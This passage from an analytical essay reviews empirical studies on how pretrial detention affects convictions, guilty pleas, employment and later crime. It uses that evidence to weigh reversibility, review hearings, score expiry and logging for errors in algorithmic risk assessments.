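The method assumes that the bail judge affects the verdict only through detention. It also assumes that a strict judge would detain everyone a lenient judge would, which is doubtful. Stevenson (2016) found that the Philadelphia magistrate who was most lenient on shoplifting was the strictest on robbery. Using those differences between types of offence, Stevenson estimated a smaller effect of 6.6 points on convictions and 5.3 on guilty pleas.

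All these estimates describe defendants about whom judges disagree, because the method has no comparison for someone whom every judge would detain. This limits how widely the findings apply, but they are well suited to assessing risk scores, which are most likely to affect decisions in cases that could go either way.

In *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (2016), Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson studied misdemeanours, the less serious offences, in Harris County, Texas. They first compared detained and released defendants who had the same bail amount and postcode and similar charges and records. Across 380,689 cases, these controls reduced the gap in conviction rates from 23.6 percentage points to 14.0. Since measured differences explained so much of the gap, unmeasured ones might explain some of the rest.

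The researchers therefore compared defendants whose bail hearings fell on different days of the week. Relatives find it easier to bring cash at the weekend, and most people who post bail do so within two days, so a defendant with a Thursday hearing has a better chance of release than one with a Tuesday hearing. Average bail was $2,297 on both days, but 44.2% of Thursday's defendants got out before trial, compared with 40.6% of Tuesday's. If these defendants do not differ in other ways, the extra detentions earlier in the week caused any difference in how their cases ended.

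| Increase due to detention, in percentage points | Conviction | Guilty plea | Jail sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia and Miami, assigned judges | 14.0 | 10.8 | not reported here |
| Philadelphia, Stevenson's estimate | 6.6 | 5.3 | not reported here |
| Harris County, similar defendants | 14.0 | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Harris County, day of hearing | 20.4 | 23.4 | 22.7 |

The last row is the least precise, with a 95% confidence interval for guilty pleas of about 8 to 39 points. The method also divides by a difference in release rates of only 3.6 points, which magnifies any bias about 28 times. If Thursday's defendants were half a point less likely to plead guilty for some unrelated reason, the calculation would show an effect of 14 points where none existed. Heaton and colleagues sensibly treat it as a check on the comparison of similar defendants rather than as a better estimate. Still,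 every row shows an effect in the same direction, even though the estimates rest on different assumptions.

The likely reason is that pleading guilty is often the quickest way out of jail. Prosecutors routinely offer people held on minor charges probation or a sentence equal to the time they have already served. In Harris County, half of detained defendants had a first judgment within three days, compared with a median of 125 days for those who posted bail. Detention raised the conviction rate by 21.5 percentage points for assault, where a case may depend on witnesses, but by only 3.4 for drunk driving, where a test usually decides the case. The effect was also twice as large for people with no earlier charges. This pattern would be expected if some people plead guilty to weak charges to go home, but it does not show how many were innocent.

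The evidence that pretrial detention reduces later employment is weaker than the headlines suggest. *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) summarises results from linking court files in Philadelphia and Miami to tax records. Three to four years after the bail hearing, detention had lowered the chance of formal employment by 9.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval running from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 2. Only 32% of detained defendants had worked in the year before their arrest. Detention also reduced claims for a tax credit for low-paid workers by 10.5 points, a statistically clearer result which suggests that the damage to employment is real.

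Dobbie and Yang also put the average loss from three days in jail at $29,000. They add yearly losses of $948 in earnings, $293 in unemployment insurance and $209 in tax credits, assume these last for the rest of a working life, and multiply the total by 20 to get its present value. The detained group includes everyone held for three days or longer, so the figure also reflects longer stays. They acknowledge that the estimates are noisy, and the standard error of the earnings estimate is larger than the estimate itself.

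### What a successful appeal leaves behind

Suppose Paul's theft charge is a misdemeanour and New Orleans resolves such cases as fast as Harris County did. His lawyer gets the out-of-state jail record after three weeks. By then, courts have resolved more than 80% of detained defendants' cases, and Paul has probably taken a plea offer. A judge can correct his failure-to-appear score, but too late to affect his bail.

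If a defendant was detained because of a wrong score and his case is still open, correcting the score restores his liberty from that day on. It doesn't oblige an employer to take him back. If he has pleaded guilty, he needs a separate ruling to withdraw the plea, and the court may see no reason to allow it because the wrong score was used in the bail decision, not the conviction. If he had a clean record, the conviction would also add a point to each of the PSA's two main totals at his next arrest. Data quality checks won't catch this effect of the original mistake, because the conviction is recorded accurately.

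Acquittal does not undo pretrial detention. Dobbie and Yang note that more than 40% of detained defendants in Philadelphia and Miami were never convicted, and that nearly 70% served no further time. Most had therefore already served the jail time that a later ruling might have spared them.

Neither study measured whether people lost their homes. Dobbie and Yang found that poverty rose more in counties where detention rose more, by 1.41 points for every ten-point increase in detention, but something else could have caused both. They also cite interviews with people who were jailed briefly and dropped courses they needed for a job certificate. More than half of people in jail before trial have children under 18, and a successful appeal can't undo the weeks a child spent without a parent.

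### When release is the mistake

A wrongful release can be just as final, because jailing a man after he attacks someone does not undo the attack. A woman whom the police rated at medium risk may be killed before anyone reviews the rating.

Detention prevents some harm while it lasts. In an earlier version of their study, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016) found that it reduced both crime before trial and missed hearings, with no detectable effect on future crime overall. Heaton and colleagues, however, found that detained defendants had fewer new misdemeanour charges than similar released defendants for about the first two weeks, but more by day 30. After 18 months, they had 20% more misdemeanour charges and 30% more felony charges. That result relies only on comparing similar defendants, because the day-of-hearing method was too imprecise to test it.

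The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Bail Reform and Crime* (2023) reports that the additional people released after bail reforms accounted for between 0.4% and 3.2% of all cases charged, mostly for non-violent offences. These cases could still include a killing, even though their share is small.

Let *p* be the chance that a defendant would do serious harm if released. Detention prevents more harm than it causes only if

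*p* × harm of a wrong release > (1 − *p*) × harm of needless detention

With *p* at 5%, detention is the better choice only if a wrong release is more than 19 times as bad as a needless detention. Reversibility changes the size of each harm. A jail stay that a second hearing ends after two days does less harm than a month in jail that ends in a plea. But reversibility does not settle the decision when both errors do permanent damage, as they can at a bail hearing.

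Whether a wrong decision can be undone gives a clearer answer in domestic violence cases. Police can withdraw extra protection a week later with little harm done, so when the score is in doubt, it is usually better to protect first and check afterwards. Supervised release has a similar but weaker advantage over jail because it produces information. A missed appointment with a supervisor is a warning a judge can act on, though it may come too late.

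### Ways to keep a decision open

The best evidence is about how quickly a wrong decision needs to be corrected. In Harris County, 77% of the people who ever posted bail did so within two days of the hearing. People still in jail after that had a 75% chance of staying there until judgment. A review in the second week therefore happens after most of the harm has been done.

The county has since changed its rules for misdemeanours. Under a court-approved settlement that Smith (2022) describes, people who do not qualify for immediate release must get a hearing, with access to a lawyer, within 48 hours of arrest. Arnold Ventures reports that after the reforms, releases within 24 hours rose by 13%, guilty pleas and convictions each fell by 15%, and new cases over three years fell by 6%. Heaton, one of the researchers, told Arnold Ventures that felony courts changed little, which gave the team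 a comparison. These results fit the earlier findings well. But the reforms also made release the normal outcome for most minor charges, so nobody can tell how much the prompt hearing contributed. A second hearing also helps only if it brings new information, which in Paul's case would require a jail in another state to answer the phone.

Another option is to suspend a decision while an appeal is pending. There seems to be no research on how this works for decisions based on risk scores. It suits measures such as a transfer to a stricter prison or a bar on applying for parole, where waiting does little harm. Ewert might have gained more from a suspension than from his declaration, because the prison service could keep using the disputed tools during 18 years of complaints and litigation. Suspending a detention decision means releasing the person, which is what the appeal is meant to decide.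 A court could order supervised release for a few days while someone checks the disputed entry or, if it considers release too dangerous, keep the person detained and set a deadline for the check.

Expiry dates on scores are also untested, but they would force officials to recalculate old scores before relying on them. Paul's arrest total falls by two points on his 23rd birthday, and a prisoner's score can be years out of date by the time a parole board sees it. Expiry dates would not help defendants who plead guilty within three days, and they would not correct a faulty formula. If the Dutch probation services had rescored everyone each year, they would still have been using OxRec's swapped formulas. Permission to use a tool should therefore expire too, unless the agency tests it again. Canada's directive comes close to this by requiring departments to review their impact assessments on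 a schedule, and whenever a system's function or scope changes.

Logs make it possible to find old cases once someone discovers a fault. A useful log would record the facts entered, the software version, the score, and what the official thought before and after seeing it. The 2023 Canadian text requires departments to document automated decisions and keep every released version of commercial software, which would let an auditor rerun an old case. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, would also have required departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and overrides, and to use those records to correct problems.

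With a full log, the Dutch probation services could have traced how OxRec's wrong scores changed their advice. But such a log holds sensitive facts about people whom courts may later acquit, so access to it needs limits.

A log of faults helps the people affected only if someone tells them. Neither the 2023 directive nor the proposed amendments expressly require a department to notify everyone affected when it finds a fault. Detroit's settlement comes closer, but under it the police notify a prosecutor, not the person arrested, when they make an arrest without independent evidence. No one seems to have evaluated what such notices achieve. Notifying everyone could alarm many people whose results would have been the same, so an agency would do better to recalculate the results first. It could then start with people whose category changes and who are still in prison or under supervision. If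 the tool predicts violence, the agency should first call people at risk whose scores were too low, because harm to them can still be prevented.

### Are human decisions any easier to undo?

Defenders of risk scores can fairly object that these problems also arise when judges decide without scores. A person who spends a month in jail loses that month whether or not a score informed the decision. The detention studies measure what happens to people after judges detain them. They do not compare judges who used scores with judges who did not, so they give no reason to think that an algorithm makes a decision harder to reverse.

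A software fault affects more people than one magistrate's bad habit, but its effects are easier to correct because the people affected can be traced. An agency that has kept the inputs can recalculate 40,000 scores in an afternoon and list the ones that were wrong, whereas nobody can rerun past bail hearings to find those in which the magistrate was tired.

Human review can remove this advantage. If an official weighs the score against other factors and records only a conclusion, it is hard to tell afterwards how much the score affected the decision. An agency that later finds a fault in the formula can then identify the people it wrongly excluded only if it had required officials to record an opinion before seeing the score. When the score alone determines the outcome, as under Louisiana's parole rule, the agency can at least identify every prisoner it wrongly excluded.
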